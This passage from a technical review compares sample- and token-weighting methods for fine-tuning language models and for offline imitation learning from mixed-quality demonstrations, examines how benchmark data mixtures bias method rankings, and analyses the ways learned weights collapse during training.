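Wang, Salzmann and colleagues address a different weakness of DFT. Its token weights change during training. A token that starts with a high probability gets a large weight, so the model learns it quickly and its weight grows, while an unlikely token's small weight shrinks. In a DFT run on the medical questions, the correlation between the model's current and original probabilities fell to about 0.8 early in training.

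PriFT takes its weights from a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. The simplest version, PriFT-prob, uses DFT's formula with the frozen model's probabilities. PriFT-mass discards a token if more than half of the frozen model's probability is on more likely tokens, and gives every other token a weight of 1. A top-ranked token with a probability of only 0.1 gets a weight of 0.1 from PriFT-prob and 1 from PriFT-mass, so PriFT-mass helps with hard but sensible steps.

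Computing the weights takes one pass of the frozen model over the data. This adds a third to the computation for one epoch of training, and the trainer can store the weights before training. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after fine-tuning on 100,000 mathematics solutions, with 16 sampled answers per problem.

| Method | Average accuracy | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 21.0% | 64.1% |
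| Plain fine-tuning | 23.5% | 55.5% |
| EAFT | 23.1% | 56.8% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% |
| Anchored DFT | 35.9% | 60.9% |
| PriFT-prob | 39.7% | 68.6% |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7% | 69.6% |

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced anchored DFT, which adds to DFT a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty recovered some of the lost variety without changing the average. PriFT-prob recovered more. It differs from DFT only in which model's probabilities it uses, so the comparison is strong evidence that the feedback loop is harmful.

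The weights also have to come from a frozen copy of the original model. When Wang, Salzmann and colleagues took them from a copy they had already fine-tuned with DFT on 2,000 examples, performance dropped substantially.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 55.3% on code after fine-tuning with PriFT-prob, compared with 43.9% after plain fine-tuning and 42.2% after DFT. It had scored 51.8% before any fine-tuning, so most methods made it worse. PriFT also provided a better starting point for reinforcement learning. After that stage, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 47.7% on mathematics if it had first been fine-tuned with PriFT-mass, compared with 42.7% for plain fine-tuning and 39.6% for DFT.

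Hu and colleagues show what frozen weights aim for. The best policy in a given context is

$$p(v)\;\propto\;d(v)\times p_{\text{frozen}}(v),$$

a fixed target that doesn't sharpen further as training continues. With data split 60 to 40 between two tokens, a frozen model that is indifferent leaves the split unchanged, and one that favours the first token 80 to 20 raises it to 86%. But a frozen model that favours the second token 80 to 20 cuts the first to 27%, overruling the majority of the data. Frozen weights are therefore only as good as the frozen model.

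### Letting the frozen model see the answer

Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning (SPFT), Hu and colleagues' own method, improves the frozen model by giving it information that the model in training doesn't get. For a mathematics problem, this is the correct final answer. Writing c for the answer, Bayes' rule gives the weight as

$$w_t=p_{\text{frozen}}(y_t\mid\text{prompt},y_{<t})\times\frac{p_{\text{frozen}}(c\mid\text{prompt},y_{<t},y_t)}{p_{\text{frozen}}(c\mid\text{prompt},y_{<t})}.$$

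The first factor is PriFT-prob's weight. The ratio is above 1 if adding the token makes the frozen model assign a higher probability to the correct answer. If a token has a probability of 0.2 and makes the correct answer three times as likely, its weight rises to 0.6. The same token would get a weight below 0.2 if it made the correct answer less likely.

A second version, SPFT-SR, gives weight only to tokens whose probability is above the average for their response. Hu and colleagues trained on 10,000 mathematics solutions and averaged accuracy over eight sampled answers per problem.

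| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.7% | 42.7% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 42.1% |
| PriFT | 38.7% | 48.6% |
| SPFT | 42.7% | 47.8% |
| SPFT-SR | 42.3% | 49.7% |

Computing the weights with a model that was given the answer raised the score by four points on one model, but on the other, the basic version scored below PriFT and only SPFT-SR scored above it. Freezing the model that supplied the weights helped here too. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, when both were given the answer, weights from a frozen model gave 32.9% and weights from the model in training gave 29.8%.

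The ratio depends on the frozen model's estimate of what leads to the answer, and a weak model's estimate may be poor. The ratio can also reward copying, because the tokens that state the final answer become likely when the prompt already contains it. Hu and colleagues encountered this problem in code, where the obvious privileged information is the reference program. Showing the frozen model the whole program gave an average of 57.7% on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. Showing it a short description of the algorithm, data structures and boundary conditions instead gave 59.7%, compared with 58.0% for PriFT and 49.0% for plain fine-tuning.

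### Shrinking an update without reversing it

All these weights are zero or positive, and in September 2026 Li, He and colleagues argued that this limits what they can do. For one recorded token, a training step moves the logits in the direction

$$w\times(\text{1 for the recorded token, 0 for the others}-\text{the model's probabilities}).$$

A positive w raises the recorded token's logit and lowers all the others, while w = 0 leaves them unchanged. Such weights can therefore reduce or remove the influence of a recorded token such as "Perth", but they can't teach the model that it is wrong. This argument covers only one token's direct effect. Since all tokens share the model's parameters, training on other examples can still make "Perth" less likely, as Li, He and colleagues acknowledge.

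Shen and colleagues discuss methods that use negative weights to unlearn harmful tokens. These methods remove the limit, but they make a wrong label more harmful, because a mistaken negative weight trains the model against a correct answer.

Li, He and colleagues instead correct the model after training. Their method, SCALE, first fine-tunes a small set of added parameters in the ordinary way and freezes them. It then trains a gate in each modified part of the network. Each gate multiplies the change from fine-tuning by a factor that depends on the input. A factor of 0.5 halves the change, 2 doubles it and −1 reverses it. The gates' only training objective is to lower the entropy of the model's predictions.

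SCALE averaged 37.8%, 43.6% and 36.6% in mathematics on three models, compared with 32.8%, 37.5% and 34.7% for DFT. SCALE's scores are too favourable because Li, He and colleagues trained gates with 42 ranges of allowed factors and reported, for each model, the range that did best on the test benchmarks themselves. Lowering entropy also doesn't necessarily improve answers. In their analysis of a two-way choice, it strengthens helpful changes if the model already favours the correct answer and harmful ones if it favours the wrong answer. SCALE can reverse what the model learned from "Perth", but it has no more information than DFT about whether "Perth" is wrong.

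### Quality or agreement

Only some of these weights measure the quality of the training data.

| Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Source label or judge's grade | Quality, as far as the label or judge is right |
| Recorded return or success | Quality |
| Importance weight with the true source's probabilities | Quality, through success rates |
| Importance weight with the starting model as stand-in | How much likelier the response has become in training |
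| DFT | Agreement with the current model |
| PriFT | Agreement with the original model |
| EAFT | The model's uncertainty, whatever the recorded token |
| RankTuner | Disagreement with the model, allowing for its uncertainty |
| SPFT | Agreement with a model that knows the answer |

SPFT comes closest to quality among the token weights, because the answer is information from outside the model. *VCORE* adds another kind of agreement. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VCORE*, give more weight to tokens whose gradients point in the same direction as the average gradient of the training data:

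$$w_t\;\propto\;\exp(\text{temperature}\times\text{average gradient}\cdot\text{gradient of token }t).$$

The dot product resembles CAIL's, but CAIL compares each sample with a trusted ranking, while VCORE compares each token with the rest of the data. If most of the data share a fault, tokens that repeat it will tend to agree with the average. VCORE also shrinks its updates when a few tokens take most of the weight. VCORE estimates that if one token took all the weight in a response of 3,155 tokens, the average length of its mathematics examples, the update would shrink to about 1/√3,155, or 2%, of its usual size.

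A model's agreement with the data can be a useful guide to weighting examples when the model is already competent and most of its disagreements concern wording. Natural Questions is a different case, because its data contain facts that the model lacks.

Training can also use both quality and agreement, with one score for each response and another for each of its tokens. Wu, Zhou and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 100,000 mathematics questions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and kept the roughly 140,000 that an automatic checker marked correct. Plain fine-tuning on these answers gave an average of 24.0%, while DFT gave 35.4%, compared with 31.6% for DFT on the original worked solutions. The checker removed responses with wrong final answers, which DFT's weights cannot identify, and the model had written all the remaining responses itself.

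## How the test datasets are mixed, and how the mix affects the ranking of methods

Nearly every method so far did well on data that its developers mixed themselves. Simulated control tasks don't come with bad demonstrations, so researchers have to make them, and each way of making them suits some methods better than others. The clearest example is BCND, which scored 1.00 to 1.09 on Sasaki and Yamashina's own mixed data, where 1 is the expert's level. When Xu and colleagues tested it on the pools they built for DWBC, it scored only about 2 out of 100 on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

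### Six recipes

Many pools come from D4RL, a public library of recorded simulator runs. For the standard locomotion tasks, it has separate recordings of an expert, a partly trained "medium" policy and a random policy. It also has recordings made while the medium policy was still learning. Researchers build mixed pools by combining these sets. The table lists the six main ways of making mixed-quality data.

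| Recipe | Built-in assumption | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of a partly trained agent (2IWIL, WGAIL) | Each source has one level of skill and repeats its own mistakes | Methods that recognise whose behaviour a step is |
| Noise injected into an expert's actions (BCND) | Errors are scattered and equally likely in every state | Weights that raise the most common action |
| Expert trajectories spliced into random ones (DWBC) | Good and bad behaviour look very different | Discriminators trained on a few expert examples |
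| Trajectories sorted by true reward (DWBC) | The best runs in the pool are good enough to copy | Learned rewards, and cloning the whole pool |
| Hand-made robot failures (CAIL) | Good and bad runs are easy to rank | Methods that learn from rankings |
| Real operators (robomimic) | Most people finish the task but differ in speed and style | No weighting method clearly |

The same recipe can also produce different data on different tasks. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* plots the states in a pool of clean and noisy expert runs. The good and bad samples overlap heavily on Hopper and Walker2d but much less on Ant and HalfCheetah. When the overlap is small, the pool rarely contains both good and bad actions for the same state. This helps explain why adding that pool without weights improved cloning on HalfCheetah but worsened it on Hopper.

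### Why BCND's score fell

BCND did well on Sasaki and Yamashina's data because they injected random errors one action at a time, so in each state the errors were scattered and the expert's choices could form the main peak of the action distribution.

DWBC's pools include whole runs produced by a random policy. Most states in those runs have no expert action for the weights to raise. Both kinds of action appear at the start of a run, but random actions far outnumber expert ones there. In the Hopper pool with the most expert data, only 9 of the 1,009 runs are expert runs, so the expert supplies 0.9% of first steps. It supplies 29% of all steps because an expert run lasts 1,000 steps, while a random hopper falls after about 22. A BCND policy has a single peak, so it would centre on the random actions at the start, and the hopper would fall before reaching the states where expert data are plentiful.

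On HalfCheetah, where runs always last 1,000 steps, BCND and unweighted cloning both scored 2.2 on all three expert-and-random pools, which suggests that their policies barely moved. The random policy's return of about −280, which is so low partly because the task penalises effort, corresponds to a score of 0. A body that barely moves has a return of about 0, or a score between 2 and 3. Random actions average out to almost no action, so a policy centred on them would barely move.

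Xu and colleagues blame the low-quality majority in their pools. That can't be the whole reason, because most actions in BCND's own comparison with other methods were also errors. It also matters whether good and bad actions occur in the same states, and whether the bad actions are consistent with each other.

*Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching*, which introduced RelaxDICE, reports the same failure on other mixtures of expert and random data. BCND scored at most 6.6 on Hopper and 2.6 on HalfCheetah. The low scores on DWBC's range-of-skill pools are harder to explain. Cloning those pools without weights scored 33 to 37 on HalfCheetah, but BCND, which begins with plain cloning, again scored 2.2. Sharpening may have ruined a decent policy, but similar scores on such different data could also mean an implementation problem. Xu and colleagues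 wrote their own version of BCND because they found no public code. The original rescales the learning rate so that small weights don't slow training, and Xu and colleagues don't say whether their version does the same.

Sasaki and Yamashina also presented BCND's results somewhat flatteringly. They left Walker2d out of the comparison in which BCND scored 1.00 to 1.09, although it had scored only 0.36 on Walker2d in another of their tests.

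### DemoDICE and the length of a random run

Kim and colleagues designed DemoDICE for pools of unknown quality, but the pools they tested it on could be rich in expert data. An example command in their released code, *imitation dice*, uses 100 expert and 500 random trajectories. Xu and colleagues' code has an option for a similar setting, with 200 expert and 2,000 random trajectories. The proportion of expert data in these pools depends on how long the random trajectories are. The table uses the trajectory lengths in DWBC's pools.

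| Pool | Expert share of runs | Expert share of steps, Hopper | Expert share of steps, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 expert, 500 random | 17% | 90% | 17% |
| 200 expert, 2,000 random | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| 9 expert, 1,000 random (DWBC) | 0.9% | 29% | 0.9% |

The RelaxDICE paper likewise notes that even the most imperfect setting in DemoDICE's original tests could have over ten expert steps for every random one, as on Walker2d. RelaxDICE's own tests used pools with a much smaller share of expert data. The next table combines DemoDICE's HalfCheetah scores from those tests with the score from the comparable DWBC test that had the smallest expert share. Every row uses a single trajectory as the expert set.

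| Test | Expert share of the pool | DemoDICE's score |
|---|---|---|
| RelaxDICE | 17% | 58.6 |
| RelaxDICE | 13% | 48.3 |
| RelaxDICE | 9% | 32.9 |
| RelaxDICE | 5% | 10.5 |
| DWBC | 0.9% | 2.2 |

On HalfCheetah, then, the expert share explains most of DemoDICE's fall. Walker2d shows that the size of the expert set matters too. Xu and colleagues always divided the same ten expert trajectories between the pool and the expert set, so as the expert share of DWBC's pools rose from 13% to 23% and 31%, the expert set shrank from seven trajectories to four and then one. DemoDICE scored 105.0, 105.8 and 59.6 on these three splits, although more expert data in the pool should have helped. It roughly equalled DWBC with seven or four trajectories in the expert set, but trailed by 30 points with one.

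Both papers attribute DemoDICE's weak results to its penalty for departing from the pool, which they consider too conservative. In theory, the penalty should do little harm at the strength used in the RelaxDICE tests, 0.05. In the earlier example, where the expert goes left 90% of the time and the union 50%, the learned policy goes left 75% of the time at a strength of 1 but 89% at 0.05. Staying close to the pool also can't explain the scores on DWBC's range-of-skill HalfCheetah data, where DemoDICE again scored 2.2 and a plain clone of the pool scored at least 33. Errors in the estimated density ratios seem a more likely cause. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* describes another possible limit: methods in this family either assume strict coverage or rely on such a penalty.

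The same method can score very differently on two pools even when both come from an agent's training history. DemoDICE averaged 94 on Li and colleagues' replay pools and 9 on DWBC's range-of-skill pools. Li and colleagues' recordings included plenty of near-expert behaviour. On DWBC's HalfCheetah recordings, no method scored above 39, so the trajectories used as the expert set were probably far from expert.

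### Changing the pool within one study

Comparisons between papers mix the effect of the data with differences in code and tuning. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) gives clearer evidence of the data's effect because it tests the same methods on pools with many or few expert trajectories. The rest of each pool is random or medium data. SMODICE and PW-DICE are related to DemoDICE, and DILO is another offline method. TGE is the paper's own method, combined here with an offline reinforcement learning method called ReBRAC. These are the scores on Hopper.

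| Rest of the pool | Expert data | SMODICE | PW-DICE | DILO | TGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Many | 103.8 | 106.2 | 105.0 | 109.7 |
| Random | Few | 62.0 | 89.3 | 92.7 | 88.9 |
| Medium | Many | 57.8 | 69.4 | 102.5 | 109.6 |
| Medium | Few | 52.0 | 56.8 | 38.1 | 97.2 |

With few expert trajectories, DILO has the highest score when the rest of the data is random and the lowest when it is medium. A benchmark that used only random data would not have shown this difference.

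Pan and colleagues kept the kind of error fixed by using an early checkpoint, and lowered the average expert share from 50% to 10%. On the full Ant data, WGAIL fell from first to fourth among the five methods they compared with their own.

In their HalfCheetah results, plain cloning unexpectedly did better with less expert data, scoring 2,318 at 50% and 3,754 at 10%. The average returns of the two pools imply that the early checkpoint, which supplied the bad demonstrations, earns about 4,000. At 10%, plain cloning and WGAIL, which scored 3,976, had probably just learned to copy it. A method's return is therefore hard to interpret without the bad demonstrator's score, since a method may do fairly well just by copying the bad demonstrations.

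### Weaknesses that many tests share

Random behaviour is too easy to recognise. In DWBC's Hopper pools, random runs last about 22 steps on average, so most states from later in a run come from the expert. A discriminator can find most of the expert data in these pools from the state alone.

Most of these pools also contain trajectories that are good or bad from start to finish, which makes one weight per trajectory look as good as one weight per step. Such pools can't test weights designed to suppress local mistakes, like those in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*. Injected noise varies within a trajectory, but Sasaki and Yamashina spread it evenly, so their data contain no hard part where errors are concentrated.

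Researchers often use information that a real user wouldn't have. Xu and colleagues used the true reward to split their data, then discarded the reward. This is reasonable for building a test, but it gives the method an unusually well-chosen expert set. Tuning with such information is a bigger problem. ILMAR's developers tuned it on true returns. Pan and colleagues' method treats a fraction of the data as optimal during online training, and they set that fraction to the true average expert share.

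Experiments typically use five random seeds, though Sasaki and Yamashina used three to test BCND's components. On DWBC's Hopper pool with the most expert data, DWBC scored 86.7 ± 15.1 and ORIL scored 59.5 ± 19.7. If those margins are standard deviations over five seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 53 points. DWBC's 36 datasets aren't independent tests, because the three expert-and-random pools for each task contain many of the same trajectories.

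### What a fair test would vary

A fair test would change four things separately:

- **The expert share.** Researchers should report it by trajectory and by step, and also for the opening states, as Hopper shows.
- **The kind of error.** Random actions, a consistent weaker policy and real human mistakes make different demands on a method.
- **Where errors occur.** Two pools could have the same overall error rate, with the errors spread evenly in one and concentrated in difficult states in the other.
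- **The size of the expert set.** It should change while the pool stays the same.

Combining three expert shares, three kinds of error, two ways of distributing the errors and two sizes of expert set gives 36 pools per task, as many as Xu and colleagues used in total. With ten seeds per pool, DWBC would need about 620 processor-hours per task at the speed they measured. BCND, which took 7 hours 52 minutes per run, would need about 2,800. This is a lot for a small laboratory, but researchers could run a subset chosen to separate the four effects.

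The results should also include reference scores for the bad demonstrator and for policies cloned from the expert set, from the whole pool, and from only the good part of the pool. Without the score for the last policy, readers can't tell how much of the available benefit a method captured.

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary all four factors, but several studies vary some of them. The generative-embeddings paper varies the amount of expert data and the kind of bad data. Pan and colleagues vary the expert share across six demonstrators of different skill. In 2024, *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* kept the expert set at one trajectory on the locomotion tasks and changed the pool. On Hopper, the pool's average score ranged from 1.2 for random runs to 72.0 for a mixture of medium and expert runs.

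*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) varies how clean the expert set is, which most tests do not. For two tasks, it builds the expert set from the mixed data, keeping only sequences in which a model labelled 2, 3, 5 or 10 consecutive actions as positive. Longer sequences mean stricter filtering. The paper then gives these sets to DWBC, DemoDICE and plain cloning to test how well each method performs when some of its "expert" examples are not from the expert.

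## How the weights collapse

A method can score low on a new pool because its weights favour the wrong data or because of weight collapse, which happens in four ways. In concentration, a few samples take nearly all the weight. In flattening, all the weights become nearly equal. In self-reinforcement, the policy's own mistakes raise the weights that produced them. In fading, a large network learns the same behaviour whatever the weights are.

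### Concentration

Many methods use exponential weights, w = exp(advantage/temperature), which turn differences in advantage into ratios between weights. If one of 100 samples has an advantage of 5 and the other 99 have 0, then at a temperature of 1 the weights are e⁵ ≈ 148 and 1. That one sample has 148/(148 + 99) ≈ 60% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 247²/(148² + 99), or about 2.8.

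The table shows what the common remedies do to these 100 samples.

| Treatment | Top weight relative to the others | Its share | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| Temperature 1 | 148 | 60% | 2.8 |
| Temperature 1, weights capped at 20 | 20 | 17% | 28 |
| Advantages rescaled to 0–1, then multiplied by 3 | 20 | 17% | 28 |
| Temperature 2 | 12 | 11% | 50 |
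| Temperature 1, advantages clipped to ±2 | 7.4 | 7% | 74 |
| Linear weights, clipped to 0–1 | 2.1 | 2% | 99 |

Each remedy reduces variance but adds bias. If the advantage of 5 is correct, the 60% share follows from the theory, and a lower share pulls the policy back towards the average demonstrator. If the advantage is an estimation error, more than half of the training signal comes from one mistake. A higher temperature weakens every distinction in the data, while a cap affects only the samples above it.

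Recent work uses all of these remedies except simple temperature changes. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026), which trains an agent with advice from a vision-language model, caps its weights at 20. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a robot garment-folding contest, clips advantages to ±2 and uses the weights as sampling probabilities, so the computer rarely loads a poor frame. The linear weights come from *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, which gives a weight of 0.5 to a chunk with average progress and 1 to a chunk with progress two standard deviations above average.

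Rescaling is the remedy that Tang and colleagues chose for AWLS. Their method keeps a pretrained robot policy fixed and trains a small network to adjust the random noise from which the policy generates its actions. In each batch, the lowest advantage becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, so with a multiplier of 3 no weight can exceed another by more than R = e³, or about 20. This guarantees that

$$\text{effective sample size}\;\ge\;\frac{4nR}{(1+R)^2},$$

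where n is the batch size. The worst case occurs when a fraction 1/(R + 1) of the samples has the top weight and the rest have the bottom one. For a batch of 256, that is about 12 samples, and the minimum is 46.

Rescaling has its own problems. If the advantages in a batch range only from 0 to 0.01, they still produce weights from 1 to 20, even when the differences are pure noise. An outlier instead shrinks the differences between the other samples' weights. A sample with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of 1.82 when the top advantage is 5, but only 1.06 when the top advantage is 50, hardly more than a sample with an advantage of 0.

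On four simulated tasks for a robot hand, rescaled advantages gave success rates of about 58% to 62% for multipliers from 1 to 10. Raw advantages gave 46.5% at a multiplier of 1 and 37% at 10. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to concentration, which is plausible at 10 but not at 1. The only reward is 1 for success, so true advantages lie between −1 and 1. At a multiplier of 1, they could make one weight at most e² (about 7.4) times another, a narrower range than rescaling allows. Equal weights scored 55.9% in a separate comparison, so the raw version must have had another problem, perhaps advantage estimates far outside the range from −1 to 1.

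Weights concentrate most when each is a product over many steps, as with importance weights for whole trajectories or responses. If a new policy gives each of 500 tokens 1% more probability than the source did, the response's weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. With 1% less per token, it is 0.0066, about 22,000 times smaller. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) used such products to estimate how well a learned treatment policy would do for stroke patients. One weight reached 9.8 × 10¹⁴, and the 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6. Capping the weights at 10 reduced the variance, but two estimates of the policy's value still differed by 0.055, above the study's tolerance of 0.02.

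Weighted cloning may make poor use of the advantages even when its weights are well tuned. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) compared advantage-weighted cloning with a method that moves the policy's actions toward those the learned value function rates higher, while a cloning term keeps them near the data. The second method did at least as well in 15 of 16 settings, even with both methods tuned for each setting. On one simulated running task, it scored 131 and weighted cloning scored 78. In contrast, Tang and colleagues found that following the value function gave no improvement over plain cloning with their fixed robot policy. A value function can be wrong about actions that nobody demonstrated, which weighted cloning never tries.

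### Flattening

A discriminator can produce useless weights by learning too little or too much. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of expert and pool samples, and its output d gives each sample the weight used in ISW-BC, w = d/(1 − d). If it can't separate the two sources, it outputs 0.5 for everything, so every weight is 1 and the policy clones the pool as it is. If it memorises the expert set, the pool's weights are nearly 0 and the policy learns almost only from the expert set.

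How memorising affects the weights depends on the weight formula. DWBC's pool weights cannot fall below 1.11. If the discriminator rates the whole pool near zero, every pool sample gets that weight, and the policy clones good and bad samples alike.

The effective sample size shows when weights are equal but can miss memorisation, because it does not depend on their overall scale. Outputs of 0.001 and 0.01 both mean "almost certainly not expert", but the second gives ten times the weight of the first. Dividing the weights by their sum hides that they were all close to zero and makes meaningless differences large.

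Small expert sets make memorisation more likely. Yoon and Seo also found that an ordinary discriminator is least stable early in training, which is when a policy trained alongside it gets its first weights. Training the discriminator before the policy avoids this problem.

Sun, He and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning*, enlarge the expert set instead. Their method, OILCA, learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, including the effect of an unobserved factor. It takes a state and action from the pool, generates a next state under a different value of that factor, and uses a policy cloned from the expert set to choose an action there. It adds the new state-action pair to the expert set and trains DWBC on the enlarged set. They report large gains over their baselines. The weakness is that the added "expert" actions come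 from a policy cloned from very few demonstrations, and that policy is least reliable in unfamiliar states.

A simpler method is held-out scoring, which splits the expert set and the pool into five parts, trains a discriminator on four, and uses it to score only the fifth. After five rounds, every sample has a score from a network that was not trained on it. Each trajectory must stay within one part, because consecutive steps are so alike that a network could classify a held-out step by its similarity to neighbouring steps in the training data. If expert samples score 0.95 on average in training and 0.05 when held out, the discriminator has memorised them.

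Learned weights can also converge to the same value if they are trained on the same objective as the policy. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) trained a classifier and a weighting model together to minimise one weighted loss, and the weights drifted to a single constant during training. This is unsurprising, since the easiest way to reduce a weighted loss is to make every weight as small as allowed. CAIL avoids this by scaling its weights to average 1 and adjusting them with a separate ranking loss.

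### Self-reinforcement

When a weight depends on the policy that it trains, an early mistake can increase its own influence. To see when this happens, take one state with a good and a bad action, and suppose each action's weight is the policy's probability for it raised to some power, the feedback strength. Since weighted cloning gives each action its share of the total weight, each round of training produces

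$$\text{new log-odds}=\text{log-odds in the data}+\text{strength}\times\text{old log-odds}.$$

After n rounds, an error in the starting log-odds is multiplied by the strength to the power n. The error shrinks toward zero if the strength is below 1, stays the same if the strength equals 1, and grows if the strength is above 1. In the table, 60% of the demonstrators take the good action, but the policy starts by taking it only 20% of the time.

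| Feedback strength | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 57% | 63% | 69% |
| 1 | 27% | 36% | 46% | 100% |
| 2 | 9% | 1% | 0.03% | 0% |

BCND has a strength of 1, so its probabilities keep sharpening. In the table, the good action is more common in the data, so the policy eventually recovers, although five rounds of training might not be enough after a worse start. At a strength of 2, any policy that starts with less than a 40% chance of taking the good action ends up always taking the bad one, even though most demonstrators didn't. For a method with a learned scorer, such as DWBC, nobody knows the strength in advance.

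The same loop can affect which data the learner collects. In *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, the agent asks its teacher for help when it is uncertain. If the teacher suggests a plausible but wrong action, cloning it makes the agent more confident in the mistake and less likely to ask for help in similar states.

There are three main remedies:

- **Warm-up.** A period of unweighted training resets the policy to the proportions in the data. In the table, it would start every row at 60%, and even a strength of 2 would then favour the good action. If most demonstrators take the bad action, warm-up starts the loop on the wrong side.
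- **A frozen scorer.** Fixed weights prevent an error from growing, as PriFT's advantage over DFT suggests, but they don't correct it.
- **Outside information.** *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* gets its weights from rewards in the environment, so an action that leads to poor results loses weight however confident the agent is. AWLS also learns its advantages from recorded task success, and nothing in the policy's training can change them.

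Only outside information can show that the majority is wrong.

### Fading

The remaining failure can occur even when the weights are correct. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 pictures of each. They reduced the weight of one class by factors of up to 256 and counted how many test pictures the network labelled as dogs.

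The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most weightings gave about the same result as no weighting. For a typical test image, 82% of the models trained with different weights gave the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. The effect also faded in a language model trained to detect whether two sentences meant the same thing. However, results with the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to stabilize, and such models are usually trained for only three or four.

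L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, each preserved part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing pictures of one class changed the predictions, but weights meant to compensate for the missing pictures failed to do so. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, also found that the weights' effect fades and that L2 regularisation restores some of it.

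The shape of the loss explains the result. For a correctly classified sample, the usual classification loss is roughly e^(−margin), where the margin measures how far the sample is on the right side of the boundary. A weight changes this to

$$w\,e^{-\text{margin}}=e^{-(\text{margin}-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 256 is therefore equivalent to reducing the margin by 5.5. This shift is large when margins are around 5, but a network that classifies every sample correctly can keep increasing its margins. As the margins grow, the fixed shift matters less. L2 regularisation limits the growth of the margins.

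Xu and colleagues prove that when a linear boundary can separate the classes, the weights change how fast a linear classifier trains but not the boundary it converges to. When no linear boundary can separate them, the weights still affect the final boundary. In the separable case, the classifier converges extremely slowly. The bound on its remaining distance from the final boundary shrinks as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

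Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a similar result for squared loss, which is closer to cloning continuous actions. In a linear model with more parameters than samples, each update adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Only one such combination fits every target exactly, so training ends at the same parameters whatever the sample weights are, even if they change during training. The result holds approximately for very wide networks. It requires the training error to reach zero and every sample weight to stay above zero, so it doesn't cover hard filtering. Regularisation helps only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data.

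*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains why weights help at first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. The network learned to tell the rare digits apart by about step 70 with weights, but only at about step 183 without them. In their simplified model, networks learn the patterns in common classes first. Weights make the learning speeds more even, but training reaches the same end point with or without them.

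### Does fading affect policies?

These experiments used classifiers, and the results apply to a policy only if it can fit all its demonstrations. At the junction from the first section, no policy can fit both the four left turns and the six right turns, because they all start from the same state. The weights therefore matter however long training lasts. But if each record includes a camera image, a large network can memorise which image went with which turn. Once it fits all ten turns, the weights lose their effect.

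Robot data are closer to the second case because no two images are identical, although noisy actions and a limited network can prevent an exact fit. Language models are somewhere in between. Many responses share their opening words, so the weights still matter there, but a long passage may occur only once. Fine-tuning also usually stops after a few passes over the data, before the effect of the weights has faded much.

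The evidence from policies is indirect. The weights clearly mattered in AWLS, but AWLS trained only a small added network, for 8,000 steps. When Guo and colleagues roughly halved the relative weight of Worse steps in robomimic's data, the result barely changed. The weights' effect may have faded during training, or the weights may have been too mild. A direct test would train a large policy under several weightings until it fits its data and compare the results at regular intervals. No such study from 2025 or 2026 appears to exist.

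If fading is a concern, hard filtering is the safest choice, because a policy can't fit a demonstration it isn't trained on. Using the weights as sampling probabilities only delays the problem, since the policy will eventually learn even a rarely drawn frame. Another option is to apply the weights to a small part of the model. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weights for retraining only a network's last layer, which has too few parameters to fit everything. Stopping early is riskier for policies than for classifiers. The chess-playing robot from the section on ranked demonstrations became more successful long after its held-out loss had begun to rise, so stopping in time to preserve the weights' effect could mean stopping before the policy works.

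### Four checks

The effective sample size takes one line of code to compute and is best recorded for every batch throughout training. A value near 1 means that one sample holds almost all the weight, and a value near the batch size means that the weights are almost equal. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) measures it in four phases of training on a maze task. A common rule of thumb for policy evaluation is that it should be at least 10% of the sample, but a method with bounded weights can meet this threshold automatically. AWLS, for example, guarantees at least 18% even if its advantages are random.

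Very different sets of weights can have the same effective sample size, and a histogram shows the difference. In the example with 100 samples, a temperature of 2 gives an effective sample size of 50, but so does discarding half of the samples and weighting the rest equally. A histogram also shows when many weights are at a clipping limit. It should show the raw weights, before they are divided by their sum, so that a pool with weights near zero is visible.

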